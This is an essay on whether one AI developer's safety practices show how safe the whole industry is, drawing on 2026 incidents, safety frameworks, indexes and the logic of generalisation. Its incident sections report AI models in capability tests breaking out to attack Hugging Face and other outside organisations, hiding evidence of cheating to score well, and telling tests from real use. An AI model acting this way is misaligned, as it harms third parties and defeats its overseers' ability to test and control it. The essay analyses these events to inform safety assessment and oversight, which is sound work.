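# Whether the safety practices of individual AI developers show how safe the AI industry is

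## The question, and the practices and risks it concerns

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and outsiders see only part of how those companies work. People who want to know whether AI development is safe therefore often reason from single companies. They may conclude that the industry is safe because one developer is careful, or that it is reckless because one developer's model did damage.

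On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models whose hacking ability it was testing had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Other companies then made similar disclosures, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, offered "industry-wide negligence" as one possible reading of them. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described this as a new stance of putting safety over growth, although by then the labs had produced only a day of statements and pledges.

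Both inferences go from one or a few cases to a whole. That step is sometimes sound, depending on what connects the cases to the whole. The same tests should apply whether the conclusion is comforting or frightening.

### Developers, models and safety practices

Here, a "developer" is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a neural network, the model's "weights", until the network does well on very large amounts of data. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars,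 which partly explains why so few organisations do it.

A frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic is a current example. It released the models Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches. The industry includes every developer whose models could cause the harm in question, even those that publish nothing about safety, so its membership depends on the harm. For example, a model too weak to help anyone design a pathogen may still be able to write a convincing scam email.

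Many frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control. Users send requests, which the developer can monitor or refuse, and the developer can also withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control by letting anyone download the weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3.2. Bengio and colleagues note that open-weight models bring large benefits to researchers and people with few resources, but that nobody can recall the models after release, users can remove their protections more easily, and misuse is harder to trace.

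A safety practice is anything a developer does to lower the risk from its models. Testing comes up most often. In a capability evaluation, usually run before release, the developer or an outside tester gives a model a series of tasks and records which ones it can do. OpenAI's July test was a capability evaluation that measured how well models could exploit vulnerable software. Such a test is meant to establish what a model *can* do, not what it will tend to do once deployed.

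A safeguard makes a model harder to misuse or steal, or less likely to do damage by itself. Misuse classifiers are a current example. These are smaller AI models that read what a user asks and what the main model answers, and can interrupt the exchange. Anthropic (2023), which keeps a public log of its safety policy, described in October 2024 a plan for four layers:

- access controls that fit the protections to the type of user
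- classifiers that act while the answer is still coming out
- slower monitoring that examines exchanges afterwards
- a procedure for finding and patching "jailbreaks", the prompts that get round everything else

Developers use layers of safeguards because any one layer will let something through. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not yet good enough for them (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

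Developers tie testing to safeguards in a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first appeared in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. That version revised the threshold for models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and add that most such commitments are still voluntary.

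### Risk, and three kinds of harm

A risk is the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. Comparing risks requires all three parts, and public warnings often omit one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning gives a harm and a period, though the period is the time until agents could cause the harm, not the time until they do. It gives no probability, so nobody can compare it with another developer's figure or check it later.

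The inference involves two probabilities, both defined for a given harm *H* and period *T*. The developer-level risk is the probability that one developer's models or conduct cause *H* within *T*. The industry-wide risk is the probability that *H* happens within *T* through any developer, or through several together. The two risks can be compared only if *H* and *T* are the same for both. For example, a company may have excellent evidence that its chatbot will not help build a weapon this year, but no evidence about what its agents will do to other people's servers.

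The kinds of harm also behave differently, and three of them need to stay apart.

**Deliberate misuse by outsiders** occurs when someone who does not work for the developer uses the model to do damage. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic cited the case in its 2026 share prospectus, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises.

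**Accidents that grow with use.** Models can cause harm that nobody intends when they fabricate information, write faulty code or give misleading advice. Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques cannot reduce these failures to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Each failure may be small, but the total harm grows with the number of people who rely on the model. At the time of their report, at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. If each person had one conversation a week, and one conversation in ten million ended in serious harm (an invented rate), there would be 70 cases a week.

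The best-known case of models acting against their developer's intentions is the Hugging Face attack in July. *The fix isn't hard*, an opinion piece in DT Next by a former OpenAI safety worker, says that OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test, understood that nobody had sanctioned their actions, and hid evidence of cheating. Booth reports that observers called the attack the first real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario. That may be too strong, because Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that no current system was capable of that. The attack was serious, though its immediate consequences were limited. It showed a model pursuing a goal against a real company by means its developer had not authorised.

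Real incidents do not always fit a single category. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked outside organisations during tests. According to ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change*, engineers had mistakenly given the models internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything, and the most recent model stopped when it identified the environment as real. The incident seems to have been partly an accident by humans and partly misconduct by the models.

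Bengio and colleagues categorize the risks a little differently. They group accidents and loss of control as "malfunctions" and add a category for systemic risks, such as the effect of AI on employment. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society, and a single developer's testing and safeguards affect them only slightly.

### The chain from one developer to the industry

An inference from a developer's published safety work to the danger of AI development as a whole has to travel through five stages:

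1. what the developer publishes about its practices
2. what the developer actually does
3. the risk from that developer's models and conduct
4. the risks from the other developers
5. the industry-wide total

An inference to an alarming conclusion usually starts at a later stage, with an incident, but it must follow the same steps from there. The reasoning can fail at any step.

*From published to actual practice.* In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework and found a few cases where it had not followed the framework to the letter. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, without which a test can understate what the model can do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look small. But the public knows about them because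 Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found, and a developer that did neither would appear to have a cleaner record.

Outsiders have the same trouble checking good news. Tech Trenches objects that the only evidence for the schedule changes Anthropic announces is the company's own documents. As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists with employee-like access who can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has since taken in such evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and from two other organisations. Their presence probably weakens the objection, though how far depends on what they are free to publish.

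*From actual practice to the developer's risk.* OpenAI was testing its models for dangerous capabilities in July, as a careful developer should, and the models reached Hugging Face through that test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could also miss a dangerous capability.

Amodei and the blogger thezvi disagree about how much careful work can achieve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" for the far more powerful systems the company is working towards. If thezvi is right, a developer could fully follow the best existing practice and still pose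 a high risk.

Anthropic's classifiers monitor only Anthropic's traffic, so they do nothing about an open-weight model that somebody runs on a private machine. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

One company's failure does not by itself show that the whole industry is unsafe either, though in 2026 that inference proved partly right. Amodei argued in September that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. By the end of that month, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. These disclosures were good evidence of a wider problem. OpenAI's incident gave people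 a reason to look for one but could not show whether it existed. The former OpenAI worker writes in DT Next that Anthropic and Meta had not noticed their own incidents until OpenAI's became public. If so, anyone who took Anthropic's clean record in June as a sign that models were staying inside their tests would have been wrong even about Anthropic's models.

Knowing every developer's risk exactly would not be enough to work out the total risk. We would also need to know whether a harm that one developer prevents can still happen through another. A criminal whom four developers refuse may get the same help from a fifth, in which case the caution of the four has prevented little. Their caution would matter much more for a harm that each developer's models cause independently.

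### Who relies on the inference

The question matters most to regulators, who must decide whether to leave safety to the developers or impose rules on all of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be permitted to police itself. Voluntary pledges might be enough if one developer's good conduct were representative of the rest. But Amodei, who runs the company that people most often hold up as the careful one, wants regulators to have the power to block the training or release of models whose risks they find unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

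Investors who hold shares in one AI developer are also exposed to what happens at the others. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation "even if our own models do not cause such harm". When deciding whether to hold shares, investors therefore have to take into account that the public may conclude from one developer's incident that the whole industry is unsafe, whether or not that inference is sound.

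A business deciding whether to let an AI agent operate in its own systems mainly needs to know the risk from the product it is buying, so it often doesn't need to assess the whole industry. The summer's incidents are an imperfect guide to that risk because, as Anthropic points out, its agents ran in those tests without the standard safeguards it puts on models for general release.

Journalists often decide in a single line how far to generalise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the Hugging Face incident raised questions about whether "the industry" was moving too fast. That fairly describes the debate, but it also takes the reader directly from one company to all of them.

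Developers themselves reason from the conduct of one firm to the risk from the whole industry. Amodei's case for founding Anthropic was that a company which built AI carefully, published its methods and led rivals to copy it could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. The decision he says he faced at the outset, whether to work in the field at all, depended on this argument.

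## Kinds of claim about an industry and what each needs as evidence

Amodei's case for founding Anthropic was about the overall risk. Other people talking about "the industry" often mean something else, such as that one company is dangerous or that all of them are. A single case can settle some of these claims but is almost irrelevant to others.

### Six claims

Here, a developer is "unsafe" if its risk of causing a stated harm over a stated period is above a stated limit, and "safe" if it is below. The table shows how one well-established case affects six common claims.

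| Claim | One unsafe developer | One safe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Some developer is unsafe | Proves it | Leaves it open |
| Every developer is unsafe | Supports it weakly | Disproves it |
| The typical developer is unsafe | Supports it, if nobody picked the case for being bad | Counts against it, if nobody picked the case for being good |
| The industry's total risk is high | Proves it, if that developer's own risk is high | Leaves it open |
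| Developers are careless | Makes it sound true | Does not refute it |
| The industry is getting safer | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The claim that *some developer is unsafe* is modest, but it may be all a regulator needs to decide whether anyone should have the power to stop a developer. The Hugging Face attack comes close to proving it for cyberattacks. The attack proves that OpenAI's risk in July was above zero, and probably well above, but a single incident doesn't establish how high the risk was.

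The claim that every developer is unsafe is false if even one developer is safe. Examples of unsafe developers therefore prove it only if they include every developer or if some argument covers the rest.

*The typical developer is unsafe.* Here this means that more than half of developers are unsafe. Someone who considers every share of unsafe developers equally likely, then picks one developer at random from a large industry and finds it unsafe, should raise their probability for the claim from 50% to 75%. But the public doesn't hear about developers at random. Reporters cover failures, so readers would hear of a failure whether one developer in nine had failed or all nine had. Such a report shows only that at least one developer failed. Good news is just as limited as evidence when it comes from developers who chose to publish it.

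*The industry's total risk is high.* The industry-wide risk can never be lower than the risk from the worst developer:

industry-wide risk ≥ the largest developer-level risk

If one developer has a 5% chance of causing a billion-dollar cyberattack this year, the industry's chance is at least 5%, however careful the other developers are. But if we know only that one developer's chance is 0.01%, we know almost nothing about the industry's chance.

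The claim that the industry is getting safer needs at least two measurements of the same developers by the same standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies on their safety practices, covered six companies in 2024 and nine in July 2026. If eight companies average 1.5 on a four-point scale and a ninth joins with a zero, the average drops to 1.33 even though no company has changed. Changes in rank don't show a trend either, because ranks only compare companies with each other. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, which could happen whether the companies as a group became safer or less safe.

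"Safer" can also refer to either practices or risk. A developer may test more thoroughly every year and still pose more risk every year, because its models can do more. Counts of incidents also mislead, because they depend partly on how hard people look. Part of this summer's rise in known incidents, for example, came from Anthropic reviewing old test runs, where it found three cases of models hacking outside organisations.

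### Composition and division

Knowing that every developer was safe would not be enough to conclude that the industry was safe. Inferring that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it is the fallacy of composition. The reverse inference, from the whole to its parts, is the fallacy of division.

Not every step between parts and whole is a mistake. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. If all the parts are cheap, the chair may still be expensive, as a Rietveld design chair is. According to van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, a property passes safely between parts and whole only if it meets two conditions:

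- It is absolute, meaning that we can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to others or to a standard.
- It is independent of structure, meaning that it does not matter how the parts fit together.

"Is red" meets both conditions. A wall of red bricks is red however the bricks are arranged, and we can tell that it is red without comparing it to another wall.

"Weighs little" meets only the condition about structure. A machine weighs the same however it is assembled, but we call a part light compared with other parts and a machine light compared with other machines. For example, an agricultural machine made entirely of aluminium parts is still not a light machine.

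The safety of individual developers does not by itself show that the industry is safe, because "safe" depends both on the standard of comparison and on how developers affect one another. People usually judge a developer against its competitors or against what its own models can do, but they judge an industry by how much danger the public should put up with. Two companies that would each be safe alone may also become less safe if they are racing to release first. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give "world-class" as another property that is relative and depends on how the parts fit together. A football team needs more than world-class players to be world-class, since the players also have to suit one another.

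We could try to rescue the inference by fixing a number. Say that a developer is safe if its chance of causing a certain harm this year is below 2%. That makes the claim easier to check, but the property still does not pass to the industry, because risks accumulate much as weights do. Twenty parts that each weigh under a kilogram can make a machine of fifteen kilograms. Ten developers with a 1% risk each, whose failures are independent of one another, have a combined risk of just under 10%. (On van Eemeren and Grootendorst's definitions, a numerical limit probably counts as a standard, which would make the property relative after all.)

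If one developer's risk is above a fixed limit, such as 2%, so is the industry's, just as a machine weighs more than a kilogram if one of its parts does. But the industry's risk can also exceed the limit when every developer's risk is below it. This makes alarming conclusions about the total easier to support than reassuring ones, but they still require evidence that a developer's risk exceeds the limit, and a story about bad conduct is not enough to show that.

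The fallacy of division, assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts, is just as tempting. A combined risk of nearly 10% can come from developers who each carry a 1% risk, so even if AI development as a whole is dangerous, a business can't conclude that its own supplier is. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst similarly point out that a cabinet can be irresolute even though every minister in it is resolute, because the ministers want different things.

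Few people would make these mistakes about chairs, and *The Fallacy of Composition* (2015) notes that textbooks illustrate the fallacy with trivial examples. The fallacy is harder to spot when the same words can describe either the members or the group. An elephant eats more than a mouse, but it does not follow that elephants eat more than mice in total, since there are far more mice. Similarly, one frontier developer might contribute more to online fraud than one small developer, while the small developers together contribute more than all the frontier ones. "Frontier developers cause more fraud than small ones" could compare individual developers or group totals, and a speaker can switch from one meaning to the other without noticing.

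### Why "AI labs are careless" sounds true

Philosophers and linguists call sentences like "developers are careless" generics. They generalise about a group without a word such as "some", "most" or "all". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains, they carry no information about how many members of the group have the property. We accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, but reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine in ten are.

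People accept the sentence "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although about 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, whose example this is, argues that they do so because the property is striking and dangerous. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning: failing to avoid a harmful kind of thing is worse than avoiding a harmless kind, so it is useful to generalise quickly from harm. On this view, a few reports of models attacking real companies would be enough to make "AI labs lose control of their models" sound right. A security officer may be sensible to act on that sentence, but nobody can use it to estimate how many labs have the problem.

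Other researchers explain the mosquito sentence by comparison with other groups. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes a formula for how acceptable the sentence "Gs are f" is:

P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

This measure is the share of a group that has a property, minus the share in the groups we would naturally compare it with. For mosquitoes the result is small but positive, because other animals hardly ever carry the virus. "Canadians are right-handed" scores about zero even though most Canadians are right-handed, because people of other nationalities are right-handed just as often.

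Failures that only AI can produce score high on this measure. Companies that train no models can't have a model break out of a test, so the second term is zero and a single lab with such a failure makes the result positive. A generic claim about labs could therefore be acceptable because the failure is unique to AI, even if its danger played no part. Hermans and colleagues note that the mosquito example can't separate the two explanations, because carrying the virus is both dangerous and much more common among mosquitoes than elsewhere. The summer's AI incidents were likewise both dangerous and much more common among AI labs than elsewhere.

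Experiments suggest that danger matters less than Leslie's example would lead one to expect. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) showed 329 people pictures of invented animal populations from two islands. The pictures marked which animals had a feature that was either harmless (dark blue wings) or dangerous (high aggression), and participants rated whether a generic about each population was assertable. Across three experiments, danger made generics more acceptable, but Mirabile and colleagues think earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Participants also accepted some standard textbook examples less readily than researchers had assumed.

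The effect may be weaker still for AI companies, because they are groups of people. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) examined a known asymmetry in how people treat generics about unfamiliar animals. People accept a generic when as few as 10% of the animals have the feature, but when they hear one, they take it to apply to nearly all of them. If the same holds for companies, a journalist could write "AI labs hide their mistakes" because one lab in ten does, and readers would think nearly every lab does. But according to Mirabile and colleagues, research on human groups by Cella and others did not find that people accepted dangerous generics significantly more often. It is therefore uncertain how much of the animal research applies to companies.

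Readers may be less likely to accept a generic statement when it is reassuring. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) presents a statistical model in which a generic is informative only if the property is more common than we would expect. Hardly any sharks eat people, but the model gives "sharks don't eat people" only about a 40% chance of acceptance. Almost no animal eats people, so the sentence suggests something stronger, that no shark ever does. "AI labs don't attack other companies" has the same problem. It was true of most labs on most days of 2026, but many readers would still think it false.

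Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) both reported on the index on 7 July 2026, but neither headline gives the number of companies involved. The index's reviewers had found that four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios names the four in its text.

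Each headline could mean that some AI companies did something or that AI companies in general do it. The four companies are enough to prove "AI companies retreat" in the first sense, but five of the nine don't fit the second. According to the Future of Life Institute, at least three of those five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) have no published safety framework. Someone who reads only the headline learns that some companies broke promises, but not that others may never have made any.

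Generics are also hard to refute. One careful company does not disprove "AI labs are careless", just as penguins don't disprove "birds fly". The remedy is to ask the speaker how many labs they mean, which ones, and compared with whom. A plain report of what happened may be nearly as persuasive as a generic. In *Generics in science communication*, a study of how readers interpret scientific conclusions, participants thought generic versions applied more widely than past-tense ones but found the past-tense versions more credible. "Four of nine companies weakened their pause pledges" would probably also seem more credible than a generic claim.

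### Arguing from the most careful developer, and from the least careful

People who can't examine every developer sometimes examine the most careful one and draw a conclusion about the rest. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, does this with Anthropic, which ranked first in the index. Press reports had linked Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran, and Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used. Krishan suggests that if "the best student in the class" is in that position, the others must be worse.

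Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The ranking is reliable, so no developer is safer than the one at the top.
2. The ranking is on the right property, the one that the conclusion is about.
3. The bar is absolute, so it stands at the same height for every developer.
4. The top developer falls short of the bar.

If the developer with the best safety practices falls short of a standard, it follows that every other developer does too. This inference doesn't commit the fallacy of composition, because its conclusion is about each developer, not the industry as a whole.

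We hardly need the argument for the nine companies in the index, since the reviewers graded each of them directly. It would be most useful for developers that nobody has graded, but nobody has established the first premise for them either. A small developer with weak models might pose less risk than Anthropic while doing almost nothing about safety. The ranking may also be unreliable because four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistakes in the order near the bottom would not affect the argument, but it would be a serious problem if a company that publishes little were more careful than the leader.

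The evidence must measure the property the claim is about, and in Krishan's version it does not. The index combines many things, including governance and transparency, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that its scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Anthropic's first place does not show that it is the most cautious company about military work. A developer whose models no army uses could rank far lower overall and have no link to any strike. Even within the index, the leader varies by subject, and OpenAI came first for risk assessment.

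The argument is stronger when applied to preparations for AI that could threaten human survival. Reviewers graded these preparations separately, gave no company more than a C-, and judged the efforts "entirely inadequate". The grades and the judgment of inadequacy both concern preparedness, so a reader who trusts the reviewers can infer that any developer less prepared than the best of the nine is inadequately prepared too.

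The argument that the industry is unsafe because even its best developer is unsafe needs an absolute standard of safety. If "unsafe" meant "less safe than the average developer", the best developer could not be unsafe. The Future of Life Institute says that its reviewers graded against absolute standards, which avoids this problem. A less obvious problem arises if more powerful models require more care. Suppose thezvi is right that Anthropic's standard of care falls short of what its future systems will need. A developer with much weaker models might still be doing enough, even with a lower standard of care. To repair the argument, we would have to rank developers by how far their precautions fall short of what their own models require, and the most careful company might not come first in that ranking.

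The reassuring counterpart is the argument that the industry meets a safety standard because its most careful developer does. The conclusion doesn't follow even if that developer does meet the standard, just as we can't infer that every pupil in a class can reach a shelf because the tallest can. Someone who feels reassured about AI in general because they admire Anthropic's safeguards is reasoning this way.

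A valid argument that the industry is safe has to start from the least careful developer. If that developer is safe enough, the others are too. This argument is much harder to make in practice, because the least careful developers often publish the least, and we may not even know who they are. It would also show only that each developer is safe individually, and their combined risk could still be too high.

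Alarming arguments based on the worst developer need the same scrutiny. The failing grades that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received are not evidence about whether Google DeepMind is careless. They could support a claim about the industry's total risk, which is at least as high as any one developer's, but only with evidence that poor practices at one of the three create a high risk of some particular harm. A failing grade for publishing no safety framework does not establish such a risk.

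### What one developer's practice shows about the others' options

A developer's practices are also evidence of what other developers could do. Anthropic runs misuse classifiers on its users' traffic and is still in business, so running them must be technically possible and affordable, at least for a company like Anthropic. This feasibility argument can rebut other companies' claims that a precaution is impossible, but it does not show that they have taken it.

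One developer can adopt a safety practice years before others do. Nearly three years after Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai publish full ones. It listed this among the improvements it thought companies could make with "relatively modest effort".

Pledges are weaker evidence of feasibility than practices, because a pledge may require nothing of a company until it applies. Anthropic's earlier framework promised to pause unilaterally if its models crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. An institute researcher told Krishan that under the newer version, the company would consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same. The old promise never showed that pausing alone was feasible, and its withdrawal suggests that Anthropic had come to doubt that it was. The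 six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is better evidence, though only about delays of that length.

Whether a practice is feasible elsewhere depends on how similar the other developers are, and three differences matter most.

**Size.** Some precautions cost about the same for every company. If a team of specialist testers costs $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. The large company's spending is therefore weak evidence that the small one could pay. Much of the cost of classifiers grows with the number of requests, so a small developer with little traffic pays less. Writing a whistleblower policy costs almost nothing for a company of any size. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan he did not know whether the top three companies lead because they are American or because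 they are the richest and have been at it longest. If money is the reason, their practices are weak evidence of what smaller companies can afford.

**Revenue.** Other precautions mean giving up business. Krishan reports that in February Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. This shows that a company with plenty of other customers can survive such a refusal. A developer that depended on one government for most of its income might not. Stopping development altogether is even harder to copy, because a company that stops may lose customers to those that continue. Tegmark thinks companies feel trapped for this reason and wants binding standards for everyone, which would change how much business each company would lose by taking precautions.

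Mistral, which releases open-weight models, told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach, NDTV reports. That objection is fair for some practices. For example, Anthropic's success with classifiers does not show that Mistral could protect models whose use it can't monitor. But a company that releases open-weight models can still test them before release, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers.

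Open release alone does not explain the low grades either. xAI keeps its models closed, yet it scored nearly the same as DeepSeek, which releases its models openly. Z.ai also releases open models, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited it with more transparency than its Chinese peers and with meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. Z.ai is a better precedent than Anthropic for what DeepSeek could do, because it works under the same government and gives up the same control over its models.

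## What is known about individual developers, and which developers are left out

To judge whether DeepSeek could copy Z.ai, or whether Anthropic deserves its reputation for care, we need to know what these companies actually do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out that most of what outsiders know about AI's risks comes from the companies that build it. That information is not enough to draw a conclusion about the industry, because a developer may not do what it has published, what it does may not work, and the developers that outsiders have examined may not resemble the rest.

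### From what developers publish to what they do

A safety framework is usually the most specific promise a developer makes in public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

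Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers worked, had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since other industries have had decades to develop the practices it includes.

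A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median framework's score. For example, if there were only two criteria, and one developer scored 75% and 10% on them while another scored 10% and 75%, each would average 42.5%, but a developer that copied the stronger part of each framework would score 75%.

A typical developer could therefore improve its framework a great deal by adopting commitments that other companies have already made. The room for this is greatest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the composite reaches 75% and the median is 20%. On analysing risks and setting limits for them, the composite reaches only 39%, so even the best existing commitments leave a lot out. The composite's overall score of 54% combines commitments from twelve companies, and no single company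 has made all of them.

A low score doesn't prove that a developer is careless, because the developer may do more than it publishes, though it may also do less. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft of the framework, and Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

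A safeguard that a developer runs may not cover every use of its models. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A 2025 report that Anthropic blocked such requests would therefore not have been quite accurate, though contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public.

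Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of the disclosures alarming, but his opinion of the company improved moderately because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about all of them. He acknowledges that this judgment assumes Anthropic did not leave out the worst mistakes.

Developers can also change a promise before they have to keep it. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including warning tests for that level, by the time it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections although its policy did not include those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to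 a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had marked the change in a comparison document on its website but not in the main version history, so a reader checking whether the company kept its promise has to find the policy that was in force when it made the promise.

Employees can see things that are never written down. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and then resigned. Robinson thinks AI companies are not nearly careful enough, partly because of their culture. Scoring a company's safety framework would not detect a problem of that kind. His testimony deserves weight because he knew both the reports and the company behind them. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and satisfied employees have less reason to speak up.

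### From what developers do to whether it works

Stelling and colleagues checked whether each framework describes a process, but did not assess how good the process is. A company could earn a high score for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

One way around this is to test the models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The company gives each model harmful requests on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm, along with harmless requests on the same subjects. Some of the harmful requests include tricks to get around a refusal. Because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless, the score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first. Two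 models can therefore get the same score even if one answers more harmful requests and the other refuses more harmless ones.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where classifiers can block a request before the model answers it. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without any classifiers, because a determined criminal would do the same. The index is therefore a fair comparison of what a criminal can get out of each model, but a less fair one of how well each developer has trained its models to refuse. If an open-weight model scores worse than a closed one, the lack of classifiers may explain part of the difference.

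The index is evidence about deliberate misuse, and much weaker evidence about models that act against their developers' intentions. No criminal had asked the models for help in the Hugging Face attack, so a better score for refusing criminals would not have predicted it. Artificial Analysis plans to cover malicious tool calls, in which a model does harm through other software, in a later version. It chose its first set of harms with industry partners, and worked on the list of risks behind the index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which develop models themselves. This is a reason for some caution, although almost everybody condemns the harms it chose.

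#### Anthropic's argument about its own models

Anthropic's Risk Report is a much more ambitious attempt to show that one developer's precautions work. It covers the models the company had by 15 July 2026, including one called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from very low in February to low in this report.

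The argument for that rating has eight claims, which fit together roughly as follows:

- The models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret (claim 1).
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm (claim 2).
- Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour (claim 3), and the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some situations is low (claim 4).
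- If something does go wrong, monitoring and other measures have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe (claims 5 and 6).
- Anthropic has considered the right dangers, and the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low (claims 7 and 8).

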